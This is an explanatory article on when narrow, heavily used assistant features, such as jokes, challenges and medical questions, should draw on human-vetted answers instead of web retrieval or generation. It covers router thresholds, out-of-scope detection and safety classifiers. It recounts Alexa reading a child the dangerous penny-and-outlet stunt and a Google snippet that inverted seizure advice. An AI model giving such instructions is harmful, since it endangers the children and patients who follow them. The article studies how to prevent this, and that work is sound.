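# Vetted Content or Open Generation for Narrow, Widely Used Assistant Features

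## What can an assistant do when someone asks for a joke, a challenge or a medical fact?

Many requests to voice assistants, chatbots and search engines fall into a few familiar types, such as a joke, a game, the weather or what to do about a burn. A company's staff can write or check the answers beforehand, the software can look something up when the request arrives, or a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) can compose a reply on the spot. Checked answers take staff time, and they run out or go out of date. Unchecked answers cover almost any request at little cost, but occasionally one is dangerous. A product team has to decide when to answer a narrow, heavily used kind of request only from content that people have checked in advance, and when to let the software search or write.

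### The outlet challenge

In late December 2021, bad weather kept a ten-year-old girl indoors, where she and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, were doing exercises from a physical-education teacher on YouTube, such as lying down and rolling over while holding a shoe on one foot. The girl wanted another, so she asked the family's Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, for a "challenge to do". According to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*, the speaker told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which can cause electric shocks and fires. Livdahl yelled "No, Alexa, no!" and said her daughter was too smart to do something like that. The case became *Incident 160* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI systems.

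The Verge's *Alexa told a child to do potentially lethal ‘challenge’* (2021) quotes Alexa's reply from a screenshot Livdahl posted. The reply began "Here's something I found on the web", named the site ourcommunitynow.com, and continued "The challenge is simple", followed by the instructions. XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa's web search results told a child to play with a power outlet* explains that Alexa has its own responses for common requests such as the weather and runs a web search for many others. Here the search found a January 2020 news article warning about a stunt then spreading on TikTok. Its headline, which Arab News reproduced, began "Watch Out, Parents". Alexa read out a sentence describing how the stunt works but did not read out the warning.

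Amazon's statements to the press did not explain how the software chose that sentence, but research by Alexa scientists suggests a likely mechanism. *Modeling Context in Answer Sentence Selection Systems on a Latency Budget* (Han, Soldaini and Moschitti, 2021) describes a method called answer sentence selection. A search engine fetches web pages, the software splits them into sentences, and a model scores each sentence for how likely it is to answer the question correctly. The highest-scoring sentence becomes the answer. In the traditional version, the model receives only the question and the sentence it is scoring. This makes it fast enough to process hundreds of documents, whereas models that read whole passages typically process 10 to 50 passages. *Question-Context Alignment and Answer-Context Dependencies for Effective Answer Sentence Selection* (2023) still describes web retrieval followed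 by sentence selection as the typical arrangement.

The outlet reply fits this account well. It was one sentence long, and its phrase "The challenge is simple" closely matches the request "tell me a challenge to do". XDA Developers also found that Bing, reportedly Alexa's search engine, ranked other articles and videos above this one for the same request, as one would expect if a second program were choosing among sentences from many pages. This is an inference, and Amazon has not confirmed it for this case.

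Han and colleagues tried giving models more context by adding the neighbouring sentences and related sentences from elsewhere in the document. On one large test set, their best version raised the share of questions for which the top-ranked sentence was correct from 59.6% to 66.8%. But the models are trained to predict whether a sentence answers the question, and the outlet sentence did answer it. Extra context would have protected the girl only if someone had also trained the software to reject answers that are dangerous to follow.

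Google had made a similar error that October with a medical question. For the search "had a seizure now what", its featured snippet (a passage that Google copies from a web page and displays above the results) gave advice from a section on what *not* to do during a seizure, reversing the meaning of a correct web page. The Verge confirmed the error at the time.

Amazon told the BBC that it had taken "swift action to fix" the problem and had updated Alexa to prevent such recommendations. Several journalists then tested the fix. The Verge could not get a similar challenge on 28 December, and even asking for one from the web produced either no response or something from "a very limited pool". XDA Developers got a generic error message. TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt* reports that several wordings of the request produced nothing remotely dangerous, "or interesting, for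 that matter".

PhoneArena's *Kids and the potentially lethal Penny challenge* describes asking Alexa about the penny challenge by name. The first few times, Alexa answered "I don't know that one". Eventually it read out a reply from Alexa Answers, a scheme through which members of the public supply answers that Alexa lacks. The reply, which a user had submitted within hours of the story breaking, described the penny challenge as a way of saving money.

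From the outside, the fix looks mostly like removal. It stopped the dangerous reply, but it also seems to have taken away much of the harmless service the girl wanted, which was another exercise like the one with the shoe.

### Four routes to an answer

Three terms help describe what Amazon could have done instead. An *intent* is the kind of request the system takes the user to be making, such as "tell a joke". The *router* identifies the intent of each request and chooses which answer route handles it. A *fallback* is what the system does when no checked item fits, such as declining, offering a link or passing the request to another route. Developers of Alexa apps use similar terms, and Amazon's *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests* (2018) describes a ready-made intent for requests they had not foreseen.

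Alexa seems to have had no prepared response for "tell me a challenge to do", so it fell back on open web search. The requests its designers had thought about least therefore went to the route with the fewest checks.

Routers also make mistakes. WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* (2026) describes a case from early 2026 in which a child in Texas was telling Alexa a story about a princess when the device interrupted to say it would love to see what she was wearing. Amazon said Alexa had misread her words as a request for a feature that describes what the camera sees. A safeguard tied to the child's profile kept the camera off but didn't prevent the remark, and the mother got rid of the device.

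Once the router has done its work, an answer can come by one of four routes.

**Vetted content** consists of answers, jokes, games and other items that people have checked before any user receives them. Suppose Amazon had kept a hundred indoor challenges, each read by an editor. The router would have recognised the girl's request, the system would have picked a challenge, and she would have heard something like the shoe exercise. The penny stunt could have reached her only if an editor had approved it. For the seizure question, the equivalent is a short set of first-aid instructions that a clinician has approved. This approach can fail because the router may not recognise the request, or the collection may hold nothing suitable. A child who asks for a challenge she can do from a wheelchair might find none among the hundred.

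**Vetted-source retrieval** searches only approved sites or documents, though possibly nobody has checked the individual passages for this use. It would probably have excluded ourcommunitynow.com, where PhoneArena's writer found many stories copied from elsewhere and no proper way to contact the people in charge. But a safety-minded team could reasonably have approved fire departments as sources. Fire officials were warning the public about this stunt, and a warning usually has to describe what it warns against, so the same selection method could have extracted the same sort of sentence from a reliable source. The seizure snippet went wrong in this way, since the page it came from gave sound advice.

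With **open web retrieval**, the assistant searches the web and reads out or summarises what it finds, as happened in December 2021. Amazon's researchers were already working on summarising. In *Answer generation for retrieval-based question answering systems*, Hsu, Lind and colleagues (2021) proposed having a model write an answer from the best retrieved sentences, because choosing a single sentence works badly when every candidate is poor. That can produce a better answer from poorly written material, but it is less clear that it would have helped in the December 2021 case, because a faithful summary of several articles on TikTok challenges would still describe the challenges.

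**Free generation** means that a language model composes the answer when asked, with no fixed text behind it. Alexa now works this way for some requests. Magid (2025), in *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*, asked the children's version of the generative assistant, Alexa+, for a story about a blue rabbit and a boy named Noah and got a charming one made to order. When he asked about birth control, the reply sent him to "a trusted grown-up like a parent or doctor". (ConnectSafely, which carried his review, receives money from Amazon Kids.)

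A current model asked for a challenge would very probably invent something harmless. If the girl mentioned the rain and the shoe exercise, it could also take them into account, which a fixed list cannot do. It is unlikely to repeat the 2021 error, because it would not be cutting a sentence out of a warning. However, while the company's staff can test the model on thousands of requests and form a good idea of how it behaves, nobody will have read its reply before the girl hears it.

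Products often combine these routes, sometimes within a single feature.

### Narrow features and exposed ones

Whether checking in advance is practical depends first on how narrow the feature is. A feature is narrow when there are few kinds of acceptable answer. There are thousands of good replies to "tell me a challenge to do", but they are all short, safe tasks that a child can do in an ordinary room with ordinary objects. An editor can write that standard down and apply it to each item. Jokes are similar. Many medical facts are narrow in a stricter sense, since the right advice for someone having a seizure comes to a handful of instructions, whatever the wording. XDA Developers gives "what processor does the new MacBook Pro use?" as an example of a request that sends Alexa to the web. That question has one correct answer, but people can ask endless other questions about the world, and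 no team could write out all the answers beforehand.

The case for paying to vet content depends on exposure. A *high-exposure feature* is one used so often, or by such vulnerable people, that even a very rare bad answer will reach someone. Voice assistants were widely used well before they became generative. *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (2023) cites a market estimate that in 2022 about 42% of the US population had used one in the previous month. At that volume, a one-in-a-million fault is a practical concern.

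Some users of voice assistants are vulnerable. *SkillBot* (2021), a study of Alexa's third-party apps, notes that many households with these devices include children, and found that parents often neglect to turn on the parental controls. A team therefore cannot assume that only adults use the adult setting. In 2021, XDA Developers pointed out that even the children's setting still carried plenty of third-party material that Amazon might not be validating.

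Speech adds to the risk because the user usually gets only one answer. A voice assistant cannot show a list, and listeners can follow only so many words at a time, as *Follow-on Question Suggestion via Voice Hints for Voice Assistants* (2023) observes. In *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, the computer scientist Martin Potthast remarks that voice-only systems usually do not even convey that other answers exist. He calls this the dilemma of the direct answer, in which the user gains speed and convenience but accepts a higher risk of error and fewer choices. The speaker gave the girl the name of a website, but on a screen she might well have seen a headline addressed to worried parents right above the instructions.

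Exposure depends on both the feature and its setting, so the same intent can call for different treatment in different products. A joke button in an accounting program and a joke request on a speaker in a child's bedroom are both narrow features, but only the speaker has an audience of young children with nobody else in the room.

### Allowlists and blocklists

A team can restrict what an assistant uses for an intent with an *allowlist*, which names the only items or sources it may use, or a *blocklist*, which names those it may not. A blocklist lets through material that nobody has considered, while an allowlist excludes it.

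The penny stunt shows how much work it takes to maintain a blocklist. The Washington Examiner traces the stunt to TikTok videos from January 2020, which the Massachusetts fire marshal publicly condemned, and reports at least two incidents in that state that led to charges of attempted arson. Anyone keeping a list of dangerous challenges had almost two years to add this one, but the entry would have covered only that stunt. PhoneArena's writer recalls others from the same period, including driving blindfolded and licking random objects during the coronavirus pandemic. A filter for words like "penny" and "phone charger" would not catch these.

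Both kinds of list will contain mistakes, but those in an allowlist are easier to notice. If an editor leaves a good challenge off an allowlist, some user gets a repeat or an apology, and the team can see the unanswered requests in its records. A bad challenge missing from a blocklist goes unnoticed until someone hears it. Amazon learned of the outlet reply because a mother was in the room and posted a screenshot. Designers of secure computer systems have long preferred to refuse access by default for much the same reason.

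An allowlist is only as safe as the checking behind it. When a team approves individual items, someone has read the words the user will hear, but approving a site only means trusting its publisher, and the seizure snippet shows how much that difference can matter. Blocklists are still useful where requests are too varied for anyone to approve each answer, because they can at least stop known dangers. For a request as narrow as "tell me a challenge to do", a team can approve every item, provided it keeps adding new ones. Otherwise its users will get safe but uninteresting answers, as TechRadar's reviewer did.

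## Why did assistants begin with written answers, and why have they moved towards generation?

Early conversational programs used answers written by people because computers could not yet compose good ones. Each reply got a basic check because a person had to read it while writing it. Once software could produce its own sentences, checking became a separate job, and companies had to decide whether to pay for it.

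### Patterns and templates

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at MIT that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, some of which took priority over others. Each keyword had patterns to match against the rest of the sentence, and each pattern had templates for a reply.

One of Weizenbaum's examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". It fits the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. The program splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It then replaces the 3 in the template WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU with the third part and types "What makes you think I hate you". If a sentence contains no keyword, the program types a remark that would suit almost anything, or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

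Weizenbaum chose a therapist for his program to imitate because it could play that role without any knowledge of the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

A template with a gap in it is only partly written in advance. Another of Weizenbaum's rules turns "I am X" into "How long have you been X", whatever X means. A user who typed "I am about to drive home drunk" would get "How long have you been about to drive home drunk". Nobody had read that sentence beforehand, though Weizenbaum could have foreseen its form. The program was also highly repeatable. In *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), a team ran code recovered from Weizenbaum's archives with a corrected copy of the 1966 script, and the program reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

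ELIZA had about 200 rules. A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot that volunteers developed from 1995 onwards, had roughly 41,000, as its creator, Wallace, reports in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* Each rule pairs a pattern with a reply. McNeal and Newyear, writing for librarians, give an example in A.L.I.C.E.'s notation: the pattern "WHAT ARE YOUR HOURS" produces "We are open from nine to five, Monday through Friday."

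Wallace noticed that a few questions came up constantly and many came up rarely, so he wrote replies to the most common ones first. The software recorded inputs that had no full match, and a human editor wrote replies to them, again starting with the most frequent. Wallace did not want the program to learn directly from its users because many of them deliberately fed it false information. The program answered everything else with vague default replies. For example, when asked whether President Clinton should be impeached, it could say that it depended on what the user meant by "thinking".

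Written answers worked well enough that judges at the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in imitating human conversation, ranked A.L.I.C.E. the "most human computer" in 2000 and 2001. But if an editor answers the most common questions first, the ten-thousandth reply serves far fewer people than the tenth and takes about as long to write.

### Smart Reply

By the mid-2010s neural networks could write plausible short messages, and Google had to decide whether to let one do so in a product with millions of users. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe a feature of Google's Inbox email app that offered three short replies to an incoming message, any of which the user could choose with one tap. The network behind it had learned from real emails and their answers. It estimated how likely a reply was by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the email and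 the words before it:

P(reply | email) = P(word 1 | email) × P(word 2 | email, word 1) × …

A network like this can write replies as well as score them, choosing one likely word at a time. Google's engineers tried this and got sensible results, such as "I can do Tuesday" in answer to a proposed meeting. But real people also write "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone", and a network that imitates them will sometimes suggest the same. Banning certain words would have dealt with swearing and misspellings, but people can be offensive in ordinary words. The engineers therefore built a fixed set of replies and had the network choose only from those.

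The developers started with a few million of the most frequent sentences in users' mail, stripped of identifying details. Software grouped sentences that differed only in wording, such as "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thank you for updating". People then defined about 100 kinds of meaning, such as "thanks" or "sounds good", with three to five examples of each. An algorithm extended these labels to other sentences with similar words and found new kinds of meaning over repeated rounds. Finally, human raters checked whether the highest-scoring sentences of each kind belonged there.

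The raters in this review judged only what a reply meant, such as whether "Thanks!" was a way of saying thank you. Nobody asked them whether a reply might be rude or harmful. However, the product had a second safeguard that a smart speaker lacks, because the user read the suggestion before sending it.

To keep the search fast, the software stored the replies as a tree of opening words, and the network extended only openings that led to a reply in the set. A smaller network first selected which messages would get suggestions. It selected about 11% of them, leaving out those on sensitive topics and those that needed no answer.

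Smart Reply soon helped write 10% of all replies sent from Inbox on phones. On a typical day it offered 12,900 different suggestions and users chose 4,115 of them, so Kannan and colleagues concluded that five or ten stock replies would have been far too few. Even a huge set would have had gaps, since more than 40% of the replies in a sample of ten million short ones appeared only once. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a redesign that kept the set but searched it faster.

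### What the Alexa Prize competitions found

Open-ended conversation was a harder test. In 2016 Amazon launched the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built "socialbots" to chat with Alexa's users about popular subjects for up to 20 minutes. The teams could write replies, retrieve them from collections of text or generate them, and most used some written rules. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes one entry that combined 22 response systems, including A.L.I.C.E.'s templates. For questions about the bot's name, age and location, where a contradictory answer would have been embarrassing, its developers gave priority to the templates.

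*Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018), a review for Amazon of the first year of its socialbot competition, concluded that different conversational goals call for different kinds of reply, so one system may need written, retrieved and generated replies. During the semifinals, Amazon's analysts judged between 20.8% and 28.6% of replies incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. The three finalists later reduced their average to about 11%. These rates cover whole socialbots, so they do not show which kind of reply went wrong most often. Amazon also monitored for offensive replies and took any socialbot that gave one offline for at least six hours, but only after someone had heard the reply.

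A year later most teams still phrased their replies with templates. Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) found in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* that these replies were generally coherent but much less varied than human conversation. One team wrote many versions of each template and picked one at random, which partly hid the repetition but required much more writing.

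Assistants gradually began using generation for subjects that had no written answers. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) described neural generation as promising but not yet satisfactory, and noted that most systems using it also kept templates. *Proto* (2021) used neural generators for themes its written modules did not cover. Fixed routines still handled greetings and sensitive requests, which were the most predictable and the riskiest parts of the conversation.

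### Set replies on sensitive topics

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook measured how much a fixed reply helps on risky subjects. They added classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to BlenderBot, a chatbot that generated its replies, to check both the user's message and the bot's draft. One classifier looked for offensive language, and another looked for politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual content or relationships. If a classifier flagged either text, the system discarded the draft and invited the user to talk about something from a list of 1,087 safe topics.

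Human judges then rated the replies in 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke bots into saying something unsafe. In a separate comparison, other judges read ordinary conversations and said which bot they would rather talk to at length.

| System | Replies judged safe under provocation | Judges who preferred it to plain BlenderBot | Ordinary replies that changed the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
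| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| With topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| With offensive-language classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With classifier trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| With classifier trained on provocations and topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

Only the topic classifier on its own made the bot significantly less appealing, probably because it interrupted ordinary conversation so often. This effect disappeared when the researchers combined the topic classifier with another classifier, and they could not explain why.

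The set replies also depended on the classifier detecting the topic. It caught about 88% of test messages about politics but only 71% of those about medical advice, so nearly three in ten medical messages would have gone through to the generator. Even when the classifier worked, the user got no help. If someone asked about a burn, the assistant might have suggested talking about paddleboarding instead. That is safer than bad advice, but much less helpful than first-aid instructions that a clinician has approved.

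Xu and colleagues also tested blocking lists of offensive words and found that the model still produced unsafe replies made entirely of safe words, as Google's engineers had feared. They then tried replacing the answers to unsafe messages in the training data with changes of subject, instead of using a separate classifier. The best version gave safe replies 78.3% of the time under provocation, compared with 87.2% when the offensive-language classifier served as a separate check.

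BlenderBot is now an old system, and the figures are not estimates for current models. Developers now train much more capable models to decline or answer carefully in their own words, and often add separate filters. They are aiming for replies like Alexa+'s advice to ask a trusted grown-up about birth control, which is much more useful than changing the subject.

### Alexa's joke writers

Amazon paid people to write jokes for its assistant while researchers were experimenting with generated conversation. When the company launched the Echo in 2014, it did not know how customers would react to an assistant with a personality. Customers liked the personality and wanted more of it, so Amazon hired writers. One of them, Billy Brush, applied in 2016 after seeing an advertisement that asked, "Do you like to make people laugh?"

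According to Amazon, nobody on the team was a stand-up comic or seasoned comedy writer. Some had degrees in poetry or similar subjects, and Brush had spent more than a decade designing voice systems whose scripts were meant to keep callers from hanging up in the first few seconds. At first, anyone who asked for a joke got a one-liner from a general pool, such as "Where do leprechauns live? In leprechaundos!" Then customers began asking for jokes about baseball, animals or *Star Trek*, and the team had the same problem as Wallace.

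Each week the team picked a handful of new topics from customers' requests, the news and social media. The writers drafted setups and punchlines, then met on Friday afternoon to review them. Nobody was allowed to see or hear a colleague's joke beforehand. Alexa's voice read each joke to the room, because customers would hear it that way. The voice had limited intonation, so the writers relied on puns and double meanings. The group might suggest a pause or a different word. Brush recalled that some jokes he found hilarious met with silence, while some he thought terrible made the whole room laugh.

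Jokes that passed went into use. The team also offered them to colleagues in countries including Germany and India, who adapted those that suited their own customers and wrote local material. The US writers read reactions on Reddit and Twitter, and when they found a subject they had no joke for, they could work on it at a later session.

This process was mainly meant to make the jokes funnier. Alexa's house style ruled out profanity and meanness, but Amazon's account includes little else about safety. Still, several people heard every new joke in Alexa's voice before customers did, so the vetting was very thorough. The process also made economic sense for popular jokes, because Alexa told them hundreds of millions of times and each meeting cost very little per telling. A joke about an obscure hobby took just as much work but might be told only a few dozen times.

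### From the database to Alexa+

In Automated's podcast interview *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (June 2026), the Amazon vice-president in charge of Alexa said comedy writers had originally helped to build "a database of jokes and responses". Alexa+ is instead "a non-deterministic system" with more than 70 models, which Amazon selects for different tasks. Amazon influences what the models produce by choosing their training data, training them further, and using reinforcement learning to reward the outputs it prefers. Rausch said the rebuild took 18 months of very hard work once models were capable enough. He did not say whether any of the old jokes are still in use.

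"Non-deterministic" means that the same request can produce different answers. That was already true of the old jokes in a sense, because Alexa drew them from a pool. But a language model's possible answers, unlike the jokes in that pool, are too numerous for anyone to list.

Alexa's replies to marriage proposals show the difference between written and generated answers. Alexa had received more than a million proposals by 2017, according to *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, and staff had written its refusals in advance. When the article's writer proposed to Alexa+, it replied that it was flattered but more of a "helpful digital companion" and would probably short-circuit during the vows. It sounded much like the old Alexa, so training seems able to preserve a personality without scripting the words.

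Generation makes an assistant much more flexible. A customer can ask for a joke about any subject, then ask for an explanation or a sillier version, without anyone having to write each one. Alexa+ also offers several personality styles, from brief to sassy, and a written collection would need a separate version of many jokes for each style. Rausch said that more than 90% of customers keep the style they choose, and that people talk to their devices two to three times as much as before. These are Amazon's figures for the whole product, so they don't measure how much generated jokes contributed, but they suggest that customers value the flexibility.

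In exchange, Amazon has given up knowing in advance every joke that Alexa can tell. Staff could delete an offensive joke from the old database, and it would never come up again. If Alexa generates an offensive joke, staff can retrain a model or add a filter, which makes similar jokes rarer but may not eliminate them. Rausch said that several parts of the system enforce guardrails. These may well work almost all the time, but the old database did not depend on a filter catching each bad joke.

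The podcast's host, Brian Heater, pointed out a further loss. When the old Alexa had no answer, it said so, which annoyed users but also served as a safety net. Rausch replied that one of the team's early principles for Alexa+ was "no dead ends", meaning that if it cannot do something, it should at least explain why and help the customer find another way. That is better for someone trying to change a setting. But Amazon's 2021 remedy for the penny challenge consisted largely of dead ends, and an assistant designed to avoid them has to be good at recognising the few requests that still need one.

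## How is a request sent to vetted content?

Approved answers protect only the people whose requests reach them. The router first has to classify the request and determine whether the classification is certain enough to act on. The software then has to find the right item and deliver it unchanged, or respond sensibly if no item fits. Any of these steps can fail, and some failures are much worse than others.

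A user with a bad back tells an assistant that there is ibuprofen and naproxen in the cupboard, then asks, "Is it safe to take these two painkillers together?" The answer should be no. Both drugs belong to a group called NSAIDs, and according to the NHS's *taking ibuprofen and codeine with other medicines and herbal supplements*, combining them may make side effects more likely. Suppose the assistant has a collection of approved answers, each about one pair of medicines. Patient.info's *Can I take Paracetamol and Ibuprofen together?* (2026) is a real example of such a page, and it answers that paracetamol and ibuprofen have no harmful interaction.

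### Recognising the intent

A router often contains a classifier trained on example requests for each intent. The classifier gives every intent a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. For the painkiller question, it might give 0.80 to "medicine interactions", 0.12 to "medicine doses" and 0.08 to all other intents combined.

If it favoured doses instead, the user would hear the approved maximum dose of ibuprofen, which is accurate but doesn't mention naproxen. Mix-ups between neighbouring intents are common. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small language models that anyone can download. On requests to a voice assistant, the most frequent error for 21 of the models was mistaking a request to play music for a question about music. A team can limit the damage by writing its items with neighbouring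 intents in mind, for example by including a warning against combining painkillers in every answer about doses.

A voice assistant may also mishear a request. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) added background noise to synthetic speech. When the noise was as loud as the speech, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025, still recognised 92.5% of intents, compared with 80.0% for a simple classifier based on word counts.

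### Choosing a threshold

The team also sets a threshold, which is the probability an intent must reach before the router acts on it. With a threshold of 0.7, the painkiller question goes to the vetted collection. But if the same user typed "ok to double up for my back?", the classifier might give "medicine interactions" only 0.45. The request would then go to the open route, where a model would answer it with no approved text. (Some rephrased health searches escaped Google's removals of bad answers in a similar way.)

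The router can make two kinds of error. It can miss a request that belongs to the intent, leaving the user with an unvetted answer, or it can capture a request that belongs elsewhere, giving the user a set answer to a question they didn't ask. *Router recall* is the share of requests of a given intent that the router sends to the intended route.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The numbers below are invented, for 10,000 requests of which 1,000 are about medicine interactions.

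| Threshold | Interaction questions sent to vetted answers | Interaction questions missed | Other requests wrongly captured | Router recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 985 | 15 | 420 | 98.5% |
| 0.7 | 940 | 60 | 80 | 94.0% |
| 0.9 | 780 | 220 | 10 | 78.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 moves 45 people from the open route to the approved answer they needed, but another 340 now get an approved answer about medicines when they wanted something else. Most of them will only be annoyed. But someone who types "I've taken all of both packets" needs emergency help, and an approved answer about normal use could be dangerous.

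Whether the trade is worth making depends largely on how good the open route is. If it uses a capable current model, most of the 45 would probably have got a correct answer anyway. If it uses the kind of web search that Alexa used in 2021, the case for a low threshold is much stronger.

A small change in a router's threshold can greatly change its performance, so the threshold needs to be chosen by testing. *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests of routers that can send one request to several destinations. The score combined recall with the share of chosen destinations that were correct. The best router scored 73.4 at a threshold of 0.50, 90.4 at 0.60 and 83.9 at 0.70.

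A badly chosen threshold may also have no effect. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. It was supposed to ignore any passage of the policy documents whose similarity to the question fell below 0.3, and to give a standard refusal if no passages remained. But the lowest similarity they saw was 0.505, so the chatbot retrieved six passages for every question, relevant or not, and this check never triggered a refusal.

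### Requests outside every intent

A threshold works best if unfamiliar requests get a low probability for every intent. But a classifier divides its probability among the intents it was trained on, so it can give one of them a high probability even when a request is unlike anything its developers had in mind. Researchers call such requests *out-of-scope*.

In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) set out the problem with a collection of 23,700 short requests, now known as CLINC150. Paid online contributors wrote 22,500 requests for 150 intents, including "can you tell me a joke about politicians" for the intent "tell joke". The other 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", fitted none of the 150 intents.

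The researchers tested three ways to detect out-of-scope requests. They trained classifiers to treat "out-of-scope" as a 151st intent, applied a threshold to the classifiers' probabilities, and put a separate in-or-out filter in front of the classifiers. The strongest classifier, built on the language model BERT, identified the right intent for about 96% of in-scope requests, but with the threshold method it detected only 52.3% of out-of-scope requests. The best system in the study detected 66%, after training on extra out-of-scope examples.

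Newer models do much better, with some trade-offs. Rodrigues and Vas repeated the test with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they trained on the data, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, which they gave only a list of the intents.

| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests caught | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Correct intent for ordinary requests | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Typical response time | 2.4 milliseconds | 981 milliseconds |
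| Price per thousand requests | None beyond running the computer | $0.25 |

The published scores also imply that Haiku wrongly declared about 160 of the test's 4,500 ordinary requests out-of-scope, while RoBERTa did this to only about ten. Larson and colleagues considered these false alarms the milder error because their imagined system would ask the user to try again. In a product that hands every unrecognised request to a language model, a false alarm on a question about painkillers means the user gets a generated answer instead of the approved one. Haiku is a small model, and larger current ones would probably improve on both figures, but a team should measure both.

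Real traffic seems to be harder than CLINC150. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used 6,492 requests from a system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. In their design, a fast classifier handles the clear cases. If a request looks too unlike the training examples, a language model chooses among the classifier's three best guesses or labels the request out-of-scope. When they sent every request to the language model, training it for the task raised the share of out-of-scope requests it caught from 40% to 70%, but only about half of the requests it flagged were out-of-scope. Sending it only the doubtful requests gave almost identical overall results.

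*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) confirms that the hardest cases are those that resemble legitimate requests. "Is it safe to give my dog these two painkillers?" is worded almost the same as the original question. A router that fails to detect the word "dog" could return an approved answer for humans, and common human painkillers can poison dogs.

### Finding the right item

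After classifying a question as one about medicine interactions, the software must still find the right pair of medicines. Commonly, a model turns the request and each stored question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The software then returns the answer to the closest stored question, provided it is close enough.

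Matching requests to stored answers by similarity also requires a threshold. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) reports that software using a threshold of 0.92 recognised every request with identical wording but only 60–80% of paraphrases. A lower threshold would catch more paraphrases but also produce more false matches. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) proposes that a language model review matches just below the threshold in the background, so that the ones it accepts can be used for later requests. In simulations, this increased the share of requests that got a curated answer by up to 136% for conversations and 290% for searches, with no increase in the error rate.

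However, similarity of meaning is a poor guide for questions about painkillers. "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with naproxen?" differ by one word and need opposite answers. The user in the example didn't name the drugs and said only "these two". *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) cites a finding by Atalar and colleagues about multi-turn conversations. Given one case where reusing a stored answer was acceptable and one where it wasn't, the distance between embeddings ranked them correctly only 62–74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

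An exact lookup is safer. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for a bank's customer service. A language model proposes a service and the subject of the request, usually an investment fund, and ordinary code checks both against fixed lists. If the code cannot identify the fund, it asks the customer. In a medicines feature, the model would infer from the conversation that "these two" means ibuprofen and naproxen, and the code would look up the approved answer for exactly that pair. The drawback is the number of answers to approve, because *n* medicines make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty painkillers would need 190.

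Even an exact lookup can go wrong if the user's description is incomplete. Suppose someone asks about taking ibuprofen with "my codeine tablets". Some codeine tablets also contain ibuprofen, and the NHS advises against taking more ibuprofen with those. The software could return the answer for plain codeine, which would be bad advice for someone with the combined tablets, so it should first ask which product the person has.

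### Delivering it, or falling back

Once the software has found the item, it should copy the stored text straight to the user. If a language model passes the text on instead, it may drop a condition or add a friendly "Yes, that should be fine!" at the start. If a smart speaker reads out only the first sentence, the user may miss a warning, so editors should put the most important one there.

If no item fits, the worst response is to serve the next closest one. Cao and colleagues prevent this by having their code ask for clarification, postpone the request, pass it to a person or refuse it. If the rules block the model's first choice of service, the code never uses the model's second choice instead. When a user asks about a pair of painkillers that the vetted content doesn't cover, the assistant could say that it has no checked answer and suggest asking a pharmacist.

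The router reached exactly the right outcome for 97.5% of 200 invented requests modelled on a real institution's. A language model given the same rules did so for 95.5%, so the separate code improved the average only slightly. Without any rules, the model chose the right service 94.0% of the time but reached the right outcome only 41.0% of the time, mostly because it had no rules for when to stop. The full router let through none of the 166 cases that should have been stopped. This is encouraging, but a test of this size cannot rule out a failure rate of one or two in a hundred.

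The overall chance that someone gets the right approved answer is the product of three shares:

right approved answer = router recall × coverage × correct matches

Coverage here is the share of requests for which the collection holds a suitable item. If recall is 94%, coverage is 90% and 98% of matches are correct, about 83 of every 100 people who ask about interactions get the right approved answer. About nine reach the fallback, which is inconvenient but safe, because the software has at least detected that they asked about medicines. Another six are not detected and go to the open route. The remaining two get a confident, approved answer about the wrong medicines and may well be the worst off.

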